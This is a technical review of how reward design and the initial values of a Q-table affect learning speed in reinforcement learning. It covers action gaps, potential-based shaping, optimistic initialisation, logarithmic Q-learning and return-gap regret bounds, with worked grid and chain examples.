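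It's also uncertain whether the trend applies to rewards people would write. Designers tend to give all ordinary cells the same reward, which random draws almost never do. The regression doesn't cover subjective discounts below about 0.55, where many of the linear program's rewards lie.

On the same grid, the linear program's reward produced an average of 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps over 100 runs, compared with 83,666 for the textbook reward. It therefore led to 29% fewer incorrect actions. The textbook reward is −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 in lava. Rescaled to make the goal worth 1, the program's reward is about −0.036 per step and −1.63 in lava. Apart from scale, the main difference is the 63% larger lava penalty.

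Faster learning may not fully explain why the program's reward did better. With a constant learning rate, noise keeps causing mistakes, and over 100,000 steps in such a small grid these could make up much of the total. Counting mistakes at several points during training would show whether the difference arises early or keeps growing at the same rate.

### The lowest subjective discount was not the best

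Sowerby and colleagues ran the linear program with a range of shorter discounts between 0 and 1, then trained Q-learners for 10,000 steps on each of the resulting rewards and averaged 5,000 runs. The learners took the most correct actions with rewards designed for an intermediate discount. If a low subjective discount speeds learning, the lowest possible discount should have produced the best rewards.

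They hypothesize that regularization is responsible, but this fits poorly with the fact that the learners all used the objective discount factor. A trade-off between an early gap and a large one could produce the same pattern. The three-cell corridor shows how. Suppose each cell can have its own reward and the learner trains with a discount factor of 0.9. The program always sets the reward to −1 for A and 1 for the goal, but the reward it sets for B depends on the shorter discount.

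| Shorter discount | Reward in B | Smallest gap at the shorter discount | Smallest gap at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The lower the shorter discount, the more the program raises the reward in B to help a short-sighted agent in A. When the shorter discount is 0.1, this reduces the gap at the learner's discount factor by about two thirds. If learning benefits from both an early gap and a large one, the best reward will come from an intermediate shorter discount.

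Comparing rewards that have the same gap at the objective discount but different subjective discounts would help decide between the explanations. If an intermediate subjective discount still did best, the trade-off couldn't be the whole reason.

The intermediate result doesn't contradict the regression on random rewards. The subjective discounts in that sample went no lower than about 0.55, so learning could improve as the discount falls towards that level and get worse below it.

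### Subgoals and dense rewards on the chain

Sowerby and colleagues also trained Q-learners on their 60-cell chain, where moves are deterministic. They compared learning curves for several designed rewards, again counting correct actions, but don't say how many runs they did.

Q-learners learned more slowly from a constant reward of −0.7 at every subgoal than from the same reward without subgoals, and significantly more slowly than from the linear program's subgoal rewards, which rise towards the goal. Both results fit the subjective discounts, which are 0.8232 with rising subgoal rewards, 0.9238 without subgoals, and 0.9510 (just above the permitted range) with constant subgoal rewards.

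The failure of the constant subgoals is some of the best evidence that the size of the gap matters. Their smallest gap is 0.0041, about a twelfth of the 0.0509 without subgoals. The initial table of zeros is unlikely to explain the difference in speed. In the leftmost cell, the target policy is worth about −19 without subgoals and about −17 with them, so the table is too high by roughly the same amount in both cases. In other comparisons on the chain, such as the one between a goal reward and a step cost, the true values are on opposite sides of zero.

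Sowerby and colleagues also compared two dense rewards, which are nonzero in every cell. One came from the linear program and had a subjective discount of 0.2128. They chose the other because its action gap was nearly zero, and Q-learners did much worse with it. A reward can therefore give feedback at every step and still be hard to learn from. But one bad example doesn't show how quickly learning improves as the gap grows.

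All these results are for Q-learning. Sowerby and colleagues mention that preliminary results with R-max suggest the findings are more general, but they give no figures. R-max builds a model of the task and assumes that actions it hasn't tried enough lead to the highest possible reward.

### Four rooms and a key

Devidze and colleagues compared EXPRD with other rewards in the grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent earns 10 only for moving right in the top right corner, which ends the episode. Each action has a 10% chance of turning into a different one, the discount factor is 0.95, and episodes last at most 50 steps. For each reward, Devidze and colleagues trained Q-learners in 40 runs, with a learning rate of 0.5 and 10% exploration, and graded them by the expected original reward per episode.

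The baselines include the original reward, the optimal-advantage reward and a handmade reward. The handmade reward gives 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other action in five subgoal cells: the four doorways and the centre of one room. Another baseline uses the handmade reward's optimal state values as a potential to shape the original reward. The table gives EXPRD's score for each reward, where 0 is the best possible, and the number of episodes the learners needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected reward, as reported by Devidze.

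| Reward | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-advantage reward | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| EXPRD, no limit on subgoals | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| EXPRD, five subgoals of its own | −0.0709 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| Original, shaped with handmade values | −0.0797 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| EXPRD, three subgoals of its own | −0.0842 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, same five subgoals as handmade | −0.1070 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
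| Handmade, five subgoals | −0.1122 | 1,010 | Never | Never |
| Original goal reward | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |

The handmade reward makes a wrong policy optimal, so the learners never reached 75%. For the other seven rewards, a better score nearly always goes with fewer episodes. The rank correlation between the score and the episodes needed to reach 95% is about −0.95, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Only one pair is out of order. The reward shaped with handmade values scores slightly worse than EXPRD's five subgoals but took less than a fifth as many episodes.

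The smallest action gap barely predicts learning speed here. It is 0.0009 or 0.0010 for six of the seven rewards, although the number of episodes needed to reach 95% varies by a factor of about 1,400. The seventh, EXPRD with no limit on subgoals, has a gap of 1.5147 but took six times as many episodes as the optimal-advantage reward. This test is somewhat biased against the gap as a predictor, because an agent that confuses two nearly equal actions loses little of the original reward. Small gaps might have looked more harmful if the test had counted correct actions.

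EXPRD's score can't explain why the optimal-advantage reward trains learners faster than EXPRD's unlimited one, since both score perfectly. One possible reason is that the experiments scored the horizons 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 but not 0, so a reward could score perfectly even if the best action didn't have the highest immediate reward. Another is the initial table, because the optimal-advantage reward makes every state's value exactly zero.

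How much a reward speeds up learning also depends on the threshold learners must reach. With the handmade subgoals, learners reached 25% about 34 times as fast with EXPRD's reward as with the original, but reached 95% only 1.4 times as fast. An early advantage in a few cells can help a learner find the goal without helping it much with the remaining decisions.

Devidze also varied the horizons that EXPRD scores, using every whole number from 1 to 20 in one test and from 10 to 20 in another. Both ranges produced effective rewards. The advantage therefore doesn't have to appear in the first few steps to be useful, at least when the alternative is a single reward at the goal.

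In another task by Devidze and colleagues, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and then reach the goal between 0.9 and 1, where a further move to the right earns 10. A move covers about 0.075, with some randomness, and the episode again ends after at most 50 steps. Since position is continuous, the researchers designed the rewards for a coarse version of the task with 40 states. The Q-learner used a finer table with 200 states, so neighbouring states shared a reward.

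They compared the original reward with a shaped version and two EXPRD rewards, one limited to five subgoals and one without a limit, again in 40 runs. The learners didn't learn the task from the original reward, but all three designed rewards improved learning substantially. EXPRD with five subgoals gave a high reward for picking up the key, which the original task doesn't reward. Devidze found the same pattern when the learner's table had twice as many positions, which shows that the designed rewards can still work when they don't exactly match the learner's view of the task. But the experiment is a weak test of the score, because the agent learned nothing from the original reward, and any reward that helped it find the key and the goal would have done better.

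### Testing the score on rewards it did not choose

To show that a score predicts learning speed, a study has to test it on rewards that nobody selected for their score. Only the 5,000 random rewards of Sowerby and colleagues clearly meet this condition, and they all come from one grid with one target policy. Comparing the linear program's reward with the textbook reward shows that the method can find a good reward, but it is weak evidence that the score predicts speed, because even a useless score would rank the faster of two rewards higher half the time.

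The rank correlation in the four-room task is partly a result of how the rewards were chosen. Four of the seven rewards come from an optimizer that maximizes the score. The optimal-advantage reward gets the top score by construction, and Devidze and colleagues already knew that it greatly speeds up learning. Comparisons among EXPRD's rewards are more informative, and there a larger budget improved both the score and learning speed.

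Laud's grid is stronger evidence than a single pair of rewards because it has a graded series of rewards and a prediction about their order. But all of those rewards come from one family of potentials, so the series can't show whether the reward horizon would also rank unrelated rewards correctly.

Sowerby and colleagues could learn more from their random sample by regressing learning speed on the action gap and the subjective discount together. This would show whether each helps predict speed once we know the other. Repeating the test with several grids, starting tables and exploration rates would show whether the relationship depends on the learner.

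Nobody appears to have published a replication of their regression, or a larger test of this kind, in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still describes existing analyses of when shaping speeds learning, including the one based on the reward horizon, as partial. It points out that proving shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't show that shaping helps.

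The recent study closest in design is *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which tests a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient on many reward functions that a language model wrote for a racing game. The score measures how well a reward function agrees with a set of preferences between recorded drives. The study measures how accurately the score predicts performance after training, not learning speed. Once their weights had been tuned, the generated rewards were very similar, with an average correlation of nearly 1, so a test of the action gap would need a more varied sample.

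Such a test would also need to cover more than one kind of learner. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and changes the learning algorithm. On a 5 by 5 grid with a reward of 5 at the goal, the modified Q-learner consistently learned faster than the ordinary one, although its lead shrank as both mastered the task. The optimal action gaps were the same for both learners, so they can't explain the difference in speed.

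## When do exploration and initial values overturn the score?

How quickly plain Q-learning learns a reward can depend on the initial values in its table, which affect neither the action gap nor the subjective discount. On the 60-cell chain, these initial values explain why learners train faster with a penalty per step than with a reward at the goal, and they can make a reward with a small gap much easier to learn than one with a large gap.

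### A goal reward can leave the learner walking at random

*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studies how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal when moves are deterministic. Earlier work had concluded that the time can grow exponentially with the size of the task unless the algorithm is extended. Koenig and Simmons showed that plain Q-learning needs only polynomial time after a simple change to the reward or to the initial values.

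*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) explains why learning is slow when the only reward is at the goal and the value table starts at zero. Every value stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the table doesn't record which actions the agent has tried. The agent therefore walks at random, or can loop forever if it breaks ties in a fixed order.

How long a random agent takes to reach the goal depends on the task. Suppose that in every cell of a corridor, one action moves the agent a cell forward and the other sends it back to the start. If the goal is 20 moves away, a random agent has to pick the forward action 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

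When each step gives a reward of −1, the first move already changes a value estimate. Actions the agent has tried then look worse than untried ones, so it keeps trying new ones. Koenig proves that, with a learning rate of 1, the number of steps to the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. In the corridor with resets, a greedy learner needs at most 650 steps.

In the worst case, no reward function could make the number of steps grow more slowly than the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* describes a task with n states in which any algorithm that doesn't know the effects of its actions in advance may need (n³ − n)/6 steps. A learner that builds a map can still be faster in some tasks.

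Sowerby and colleagues say their result on the 60-cell chain replicates this finding. Q-learners learned faster with the step cost than with the goal reward, as the action gaps predict. But the chain isn't one of the tasks where random exploration takes exponential time. From the left end, a random walk reaches the goal after 59 × 60 = 3,540 steps on average.

Most of the delay comes after the first success, because value spreads back by only one cell per episode. In the second episode the agent again walks at random all the way to the goal, in the third it walks at random until it is one cell away, and so on. An agent that makes no exploratory moves and breaks ties at random takes about 77,000 steps on average to learn the whole chain.

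### The same gap with a different learning speed

We can test whether the action gap causes the difference by choosing a goal reward that has the same action gaps as the step cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal reward of 20 gives an agent n steps from the goal a value of 20 × 0.95^n. A cost of 1 per step gives that agent a value of −20 + 20 × 0.95^n. The two values differ by 20 in every cell, so each action gap is the same under both rewards, and the smallest is 0.0485.

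With the 0.01 threshold, the subjective discount is about 0.917 for the goal reward of 20 and 0.925 for the step cost, so the goal reward is at least as good by this measure too.

Making the goal reward 20 times larger doesn't change the choices of a learner whose initial values are all zero. The learner still walks at random for 3,540 steps on average before it first finds the goal, and needs about 77,000 steps to learn the chain.

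A greedy learner with the step cost does far better. Suppose its learning rate is 1, and read each entry with its sign reversed, as an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal. Koenig proves that the learner then makes the same choices with discounting as without, so we can leave discounting out. If u(s) is the lowest estimate in cell s, a move from s to s′ raises the sum of all the estimates by

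1 + u(s′) − u(s).

Over an episode, the u terms cancel except at the two ends. The number of steps therefore equals the total rise in the estimates plus the estimate for the starting cell, which is never more than 59. The estimates can't exceed the true costs, which add up to 3,657. Bumping into the wall at the left end adds at most 59 steps. Over its whole training, the step-cost learner can therefore waste at most 3,716 steps, counting every step beyond the 59 that each episode needs. With a goal reward of 1 or 20 instead, the learner wastes about 74,000 steps on average. A lower learning rate narrows this difference, because the step-cost learner then has to try each action more often.

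The reward with the larger gap can even be slower to learn. A learner whose initial values are all zero makes the same choices with a step cost of 0.05 as with a step cost of 1, although the smallest gap falls to 0.0024. The goal reward of 20 therefore has a gap 20 times as large as that of the 0.05 step cost, yet the learner wastes about 20 times as many steps with it. Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 doesn't prevent this. A goal reward of 1 has a gap of 0.0024 and a step cost of 0.04 has a gap of 0.0019, but the step cost is much faster to learn.

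### One reward with different initial values

Learners learn faster with the step cost because initializing the value table to zero is optimistic for it. Every true value is negative, so all the entries start too high, and whatever the learner tries turns out worse than estimated. With the goal reward, the true values are positive, so the same initial entries are too low.

Starting every entry at 20 makes the learner with the goal reward of 20 as optimistic as the learner with the step cost and a table of zeros. For an ordinary move, the update target is then 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the first learner and −1 for the second, each 1 below the starting entry. The two tables differ by exactly 20 throughout training, so they always rank the actions the same way.

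If a reward on this chain gives g at the goal and c in every other cell, and g is greater than 20c, then learning it from a table of zeros is equivalent to learning a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere from a table with initial value −20c/(g − 20c).

| Reward at the goal | Reward in other cells | Smallest gap | Equivalent initial value for a goal reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0 |
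| 20 | 0 | 0.0485 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.95 |

Sowerby and colleagues compared the rewards in the first, fourth and fifth rows. They correctly predicted that the step cost and the combined reward would perform about equally well and both would beat the goal reward. The initial values in the last column predict the same order, so this comparison can't count as evidence for the action gap.

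Koenig had already shown that the choice of reward isn't essential here. Q-learning has the same cubic limit with a goal reward of 1 and every table entry starting at 1 as it does with the step cost and every entry starting at 0.

### How much optimism is enough

A learner can explore well even if its initial values don't exceed the true values. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, consider tasks where every move gives the same reward r except the move into the goal. An agent that never finds the goal collects a total discounted reward of r/(1 − γ), which is the threshold for the initial values. Before the agent first reaches the goal, an update moves an entry in the value table from its initial value towards this threshold.

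- If the table starts above the threshold, tried actions lose value and the agent explores systematically.
- If it starts exactly at the threshold, the agent walks at random.
- If it starts below the threshold, tried actions gain value. The agent repeats them and goes round in circles.

For a goal reward, the threshold is zero, so a small positive initial value is enough to make the agent explore systematically. On the chain, 0.01 does this even though it is below the true value of every cell. For a reward of −1 per step with a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is −20, and a table of zeros is well above it.

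Matignon and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 maze with a goal reward of 1, averaging 50 runs. Learners with positive initial values found the goal sooner in the first trials than those that started at zero. But after some trials they took more steps to reach it because they were still exploring, and they explored more when the initial value was higher. Learners with negative initial values took so long to reach the goal that Matignon and colleagues left out their results.

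They also tried initial values that rise smoothly near the goal, and these made learning much faster. They prefer this to reward shaping, which they consider risky. But their initial values depend only on the state, so a designer could get exactly the same effect by using them as the potential in potential-based shaping.

### When shaping is the same as changing the table

This follows from a general result of Wiewiora. Suppose two learners have the same experiences. One receives the original reward plus shaping rewards from a potential Φ, and starts from some table. The other receives only the original reward, and starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Every update then changes both tables by the same amount. For example, shaping the goal reward of 20 with a potential of 20 in every cell gives the step cost, because 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1.

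The equivalence depends on several conditions:

- Both learners use the same learning rate and choose actions only by the differences between entries for the same state.
- The potential stays fixed during training.
- The potential is zero once an episode has ended, including when a time limit cuts it short.

The requirement that both learners have the same experiences is fairly easy to meet. Their tables rank the actions identically at the start, so with the same random numbers they choose the same action, see the same result and make the same update, which leaves the rankings identical at the next step. A tabular ε-greedy learner meets the conditions whenever the potential is fixed and is zero at the end of each episode, although *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls them unrealistically strict.

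This need not hold for other learners. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, and a learner that plans with a model of the task doesn't use its initial values in the same way. *Automatic Reward Shaping* cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2022) that some forms of shaping speed up model-based learners. For ε-greedy learners, it cites Dann and colleagues (2022), who found that efficiency depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potential.

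Because of this equivalence, shortening the reward horizon in Laud's experiments on the 100-by-100 grid amounted to giving the learner more accurate initial values. Changing only those values and leaving the reward alone would have produced the same learning curves.

The reward horizon therefore predicts learning speed only for a given table of initial values. If a designer shapes the reward to a horizon of 1 and then subtracts the potential from every initial entry, the learner will be as slow as it was without shaping, although the horizon is still 1. Laud's results remain useful for learners whose values start near zero, as is common.

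### The ideal reward with the wrong initial values

The optimal-advantage reward is also sensitive to the table's initial values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal state values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Learners with initial values of zero converged quickly, but those with initial values of −1 or 1 didn't converge within 100,000 steps.

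With initial values of 1, learning is slow because every entry has to fall to zero or below. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the other grid experiments, an entry falls by only about 0.5% per visit at first. The grid has about 2,500 entries, so 100,000 steps allow about 40 visits to each, which would lower a typical entry only to about 0.8.

With initial values of −1, a small action gap can lead a greedy learner to repeat a wrong action. When the learner first tries an action that is worse than the best by Δ, the update's target is −Δ − 0.95. If Δ is less than 0.05, this target is above −1, so the wrong action's estimated value rises and a greedy learner chooses it over the actions it hasn't tried. On this grid, moving away from the goal is worse than the best action by less than 0.05 in every cell more than 14 moves from the goal.

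In general, if all entries start at −q, a wrong action looks bad at the first try only if

Δ > (1 − γ)q.

Learning can still work from more pessimistic initial values when the reward has a larger action gap, so the gap can affect learning speed even when nothing in the task is random.

Learners with initial values slightly below zero did best. When values start at exactly zero, untried actions tie with the best action, and after a few exploratory moves the agent can reach states where it hasn't tried enough actions to tell them apart. Starting slightly below zero breaks these ties in favour of the best action once the learner has found it. Müller and Kudenko give this initial value as 0.01 but call it pessimistic, so they probably mean −0.01.

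Their remedy for a badly chosen table is to add a constant to the potential. The constant changes every reward by the same amount b, except on moves that end the episode. The best choice is

b = (1 − γ)·(initial value) − (ordinary reward),

which places the initial values exactly at the threshold of Matignon and colleagues. The potential then decides which moves raise an entry and which lower it.

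Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a goal reward and initial values of −1, 0 or 1, learners found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial value. With a reward of −1 per step and the matching b, some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The large negative potential creates a large bonus whenever an episode ends, even at the time limit, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

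### Tiered rewards from low and high initial values

Shaping can also make exploration worse. Zhou and colleagues trained Q-learners on a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. They divided the states into six tiers by the agent's progress. Their Tiered Reward gives 0 in the top tier and increasingly large penalties in the lower ones. They compared it with a penalty of 1 per step, both with and without shaping that used the tier rewards as the potential.

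When all initial values were zero, learners with the shaped reward were orders of magnitude slower than those with the plain step penalty. Zhou and colleagues explain that discounting makes the shaping term positive when the agent stays in the same tier. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential in the lowest tier is −11,111δ, where δ is a small constant that the designer chooses. A move within that tier earns 0.1 × 11,111δ from shaping. When δ is more than about 0.0009, this outweighs the step penalty, and the agent values wandering without a flag above any action it hasn't tried.

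Wiewiora's equivalence gives the same answer. The shaped learner behaves like one that has only the step penalty and initial values of −11,111δ in the lowest tier. The threshold for a penalty of 1 per step is −10, so these values are too pessimistic for the same values of δ.

Zhou and colleagues then started all the entries at 100,000, which made the agents explore systematically with all three rewards. The agents took longer to reach the goal early in training because they had more to explore. Tiered Reward produced the fastest learning, as it had when the entries started at zero. Initial values from 1,000 to 10 billion gave similar results.

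This shows that rewards can differ in learning speed even when the table's initial values are very optimistic for all of them. But the lead may come partly from scale, because the lower tiers' penalties are much larger than the step penalty unless δ is tiny. High initial values have to fall before the rewards can determine the ranking of the actions, and this happens sooner when the rewards are larger. In value iteration with a discount factor of 0.9, making all the rewards ten times as large without changing the high initial values saves about 22 sweeps.

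### A limit on what shaping can do

So far, the effect of shaping has depended on the table. Dai and Walter (2019) studied expected hitting costs instead and found that shaping can't change them much. The hitting cost from one state to another is the lowest expected total cost of getting there under any policy. It matters in tasks that continue indefinitely, where a learner may have to travel from any state to any other.

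The limit is easiest to explain without discounting. Shaping changes the cost of every route from s to s′ by Φ(s) − Φ(s′) and the cost of every route back by the opposite amount, so the cost of a round trip stays the same. If all costs must stay at or above zero, the direction with the higher cost must still account for at least half the round-trip cost, so shaping can at most halve the highest hitting cost.

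On a 60-cell chain with no terminal state, travelling from one end to the other has a cost of 59 in either direction. Any shaping potential that lowers the cost in one direction raises it in the other, so the larger of the two can't fall below 59. Shaping can still help greatly in an episodic task, because the agent only has to learn to travel towards the goal.

### Comparing rewards with the same optimism

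Experimenters comparing rewards normally keep the exploration rule and initial values fixed, and the gap may then help to predict which reward is learned faster, despite these results. One reason to expect this is the tolerance for pessimistic tables. Another is noise, since optimistic initial values don't reduce the number of samples a learner needs to tell two close actions apart.

However, learners that start from the same table can differ in how optimistic they are. Across the 5,000 random rewards of Sowerby and colleagues, the average value of a state could vary widely. If all the learners started from zeros, some began with entries far too high and others far too low. This could explain part of the scatter around their regression line, and also part of the trend if rewards with a low subjective discount tended to have lower values.

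Adding the average optimal state value to the regression as another predictor would test this. An experimenter could also set the initial values separately for each reward, for instance to that reward's average optimal state value. Another option is a learner with built-in optimism, such as R-max, which would explore the chain the same way under all five rewards in the table above until it first reached the goal.

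Of the published comparisons, the chain with and without constant subgoals comes closest to a fair test, because initial values of zero were about equally optimistic in both cases. Adding the subgoals shrank the action gap and slowed learning.

A designer who can set the learner's initial values can get the exploration benefit of a step cost by raising those values and keeping the goal reward. If someone else controls the learner and its values start at zero, the designer can make it optimistic only through the reward. Adding a step cost does this and requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

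## Is it the size of the gap or its evenness across states that counts?

A task has one action gap per state, and a score has to reduce them to a single number. The best way to do this depends on what the learner is supposed to get right and whether it keeps a separate table entry for every state.

### Three ways to summarize the gaps

Sowerby and colleagues use the smallest gap, while Ng and Russell use the sum of the gaps. The sum ranks reward functions in the same order as the average gap. A third option is to weight each gap by how often good policies visit its state, as Farahmand's condition on small gaps does.

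Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, making 90% of its decisions in a hallway and 10% in a storeroom. The table compares three rewards, A, B and C, that make the same policy optimal. The last two rows use the earlier formula for telling two actions apart, n = 8σ²/g², with σ = 1, and assume the learner tries both actions equally often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the hallway | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
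| Gap in the storeroom | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Smallest gap** | **0.2** | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **Average gap** | 0.2 | **0.3** | 0.275 |
| **Average weighted by visits** | 0.2 | 0.14 | **0.455** |
| Decisions until the hallway is learned | 440 | 1,800 | 70 |
| Decisions until both are learned | 4,000 | 1,800 | 64,000 |

Each summary ranks a different reward first. The smallest gap puts A first, but the learner masters the whole policy sooner with B, because B's small gap is in a place the robot visits constantly. The average correctly ranks B above A, but it also ranks C above A, although C takes 16 times as long. The weighted average puts C first, and C is the best choice if occasional mistakes in the storeroom don't matter.

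The time to learn the whole policy depends on the state where the visit frequency times the squared gap is smallest. None of the three summaries measures this product, but the smallest gap comes closest when the learner visits all states about equally often.

### The argument that uneven gaps are the problem

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli concluded that learners with low discount factors often do badly because their action gaps differ too much in size from state to state. The common explanation had been that the gaps were too small.

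Van Seijen and colleagues used a test task with a chain of 50 states and a terminal state at each end. The agent can try to move left or right, but with some probability it moves the opposite way. It receives a reward only at the ends, and always trying to move left is optimal for every discount factor. To remove the effects of exploration, they updated every action in every state in each sweep, with a learning rate of 0.001. They counted a policy as a success only if it chose left in all 50 states.

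The learners stored their values in overlapping tiles, each covering 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. A width of 1 gives an ordinary table. With wider tiles, an update in one state also changes the values of its neighbours, although the tiles can still represent the correct values exactly.

The tabular learner performed well at every discount factor. With wider tiles, performance after 100,000 sweeps dropped sharply once the discount factor fell below a threshold, and the threshold rose with tile width. Low discount factors therefore hurt only learners whose states shared parameters.

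Van Seijen and colleagues then tested two explanations based on small gaps. They multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. Separately, they added 100 to all action values, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Neither change affected performance significantly.

The first test is weaker than it looks because, as the paper notes, scaling the values doesn't affect most tabular and linear methods. The test rules out the absolute size of the gap as the cause, but a gap could still be too small relative to the learner's errors, which grow with the rewards.

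Van Seijen and colleagues measure unevenness by the *action-gap deviation* κ, the standard deviation of log₁₀(gap) over all states with a nonzero gap. Multiplying every gap by the same number doesn't change κ. If moves always succeed and the only reward is 1 at the left end, κ is about 0.64 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.3 at 0.5. At 0.5, the gap falls from 0.75 next to the reward to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at the far end.

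They suggest that uneven gaps hurt learning because training minimizes the squared error, which may produce errors of similar size across states. An error of 0.01 does no harm in states next to the reward but hides the gap in the states farthest from it. They say further experiments are needed to confirm this explanation.

### Making the gaps even with logarithms

To test the hypothesis, van Seijen and colleagues needed to make the gaps more even without changing the optimal policy. Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores a transformed value

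f(x) = c·ln(x + γ^k) + d

in place of each action value x. The constants c and d set the scale and the starting point. The term γ^k keeps the logarithm finite when x is zero, and k is roughly the longest distance to a reward of 1 at which the method can still represent the gap accurately.

The logarithm helps because values on a chain shrink by a constant factor with every step away from the reward. When moves always succeed, going left from a state n steps from the end is worth γ^(n−1), and going right first is worth γ^(n+1). The difference between their logarithms is 2·ln(1/γ), which doesn't depend on n. At a discount factor of 0.5 it is about 1.39 in nearly every state.

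The simplest version of the method converts the next state's value back to the ordinary scale, adds the reward, and takes the logarithm of the result. This works only for deterministic tasks with no negative rewards, so the full method has two additions:

- The average of several logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so random outcomes would make the estimates too low. The learner therefore first averages on the ordinary scale with a small learning rate, and only then updates the logarithm.
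- A logarithm can't represent negative values, so the learner keeps one table for positive rewards and another for the size of negative rewards. It chooses actions by the difference between them on the ordinary scale.

The paper proves that the tabular method converges to the optimal action values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, provided the learning rate on the ordinary scale also goes to zero. On the 50-state chain, the method solved the problem that wide tiles had caused at low discount factors. But the gaps in the table for negative rewards were still uneven, so success doesn't require the gaps to be even throughout.

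Van Seijen and colleagues also tested the method on 55 Atari video games by adapting the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. On six games used for tuning, the best discount factor they tried was 0.96 for the logarithmic version and 0.99 for the original. The logarithmic version performed strongly across the 55 games. However, these results are weak evidence about evenness, because much lower discount factors gave worse results and the researchers suspect that other effects contributed to the method's success.

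### Evenness does not explain the tabular results

A table can represent a large gap in one state and a tiny one in another without conflict, and noise need not create a conflict either. Suppose moves on the 50-state chain go the wrong way with probability 0.25. The gap is tiny far from the reward, but the noise is smaller there by the same factor. So once the values of the neighbouring states have settled, the formula n = 8σ²/g² gives 6 samples of each action in every state, at any discount factor.

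Evenness also can't explain the best-known result on the 60-cell chain of Sowerby and colleagues. At a discount factor of 0.95, the gap in every cell is exactly 20 times as large under the step cost as under the goal reward. The two rewards therefore have the same action-gap deviation, but an agent that starts from a table of zeros learns much faster from the step cost. Potential-based shaping also leaves the deviation unchanged.

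The constant subgoal rewards on that chain slowed learning and shrank the smallest gap, but they also made the gaps more uneven, raising the deviation from about 0.39 to 0.59. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of gap size and evenness, although only size has a clear mechanism for affecting a learner that uses a table.

The two measures often agree when the rewards have a limited range. If the largest gaps under two rewards are similar, the reward with the smaller minimum gap usually has more uneven gaps. Maximizing the smallest gap tends to even out the gaps, as in the three-cell corridor, where it made both gaps 0.99. A designer who expects the learner to use a neural network could therefore start with the same linear program and then check the deviation.

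### Small gaps that come after a big mistake

A learner may never need to resolve a small gap in a state that it can reach only by making a serious mistake. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. The car needs to learn to stop at the light, which is easy because the gap there is large. Once it has learned this, it doesn't need to learn how to steer to make the crash slightly less severe.

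The formal example has two decisions. In state s₁, the right action leads to a return of c + ε, and the wrong one leads to s₂, where the agent can get ε or 0. The gap is therefore c in s₁ and ε in s₂. Earlier bounds on regret, the value a learner loses while learning, grow with 1/c + 1/ε. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that sum is 102, and the unimportant choice in s₂ accounts for 100 of it.

Dann and colleagues replace the gap with the *return gap*. For episodes of H steps, the return gap of action a in state s is the larger of two numbers:

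- the ordinary gap V*(s) − Q*(s,a);
- 1/H times the expected sum of the gaps of all actions taken up to and including a in s. This expectation covers only episodes that reach the action and include at least one mistake by then, and it is taken for the policy that makes it smallest.

If taking the action is not a mistake and no policy can reach it after a mistake, its return gap is zero and it drops out of the bound. The sum of gaps appears because the expected value lost in an episode equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken.

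In the example, with H = 2, the wrong action in s₂ has a return gap of (0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.255, compared with an ordinary gap of 0.01. The better action in s₂ has a return gap of 0.25. The inverse return gaps of the three actions that count add up to about 10.

For StrongEuler, an algorithm that builds a model of the task and explores optimistically, Dann and colleagues show that the regret over K episodes is at most roughly

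Σ [ variance(s,a) / return gap(s,a) ] · log K,

where the sum includes only actions with a positive return gap. The variance is that of the immediate reward plus that of the next state's optimal value. The expression leaves out terms that don't grow with the inverse of the gaps.

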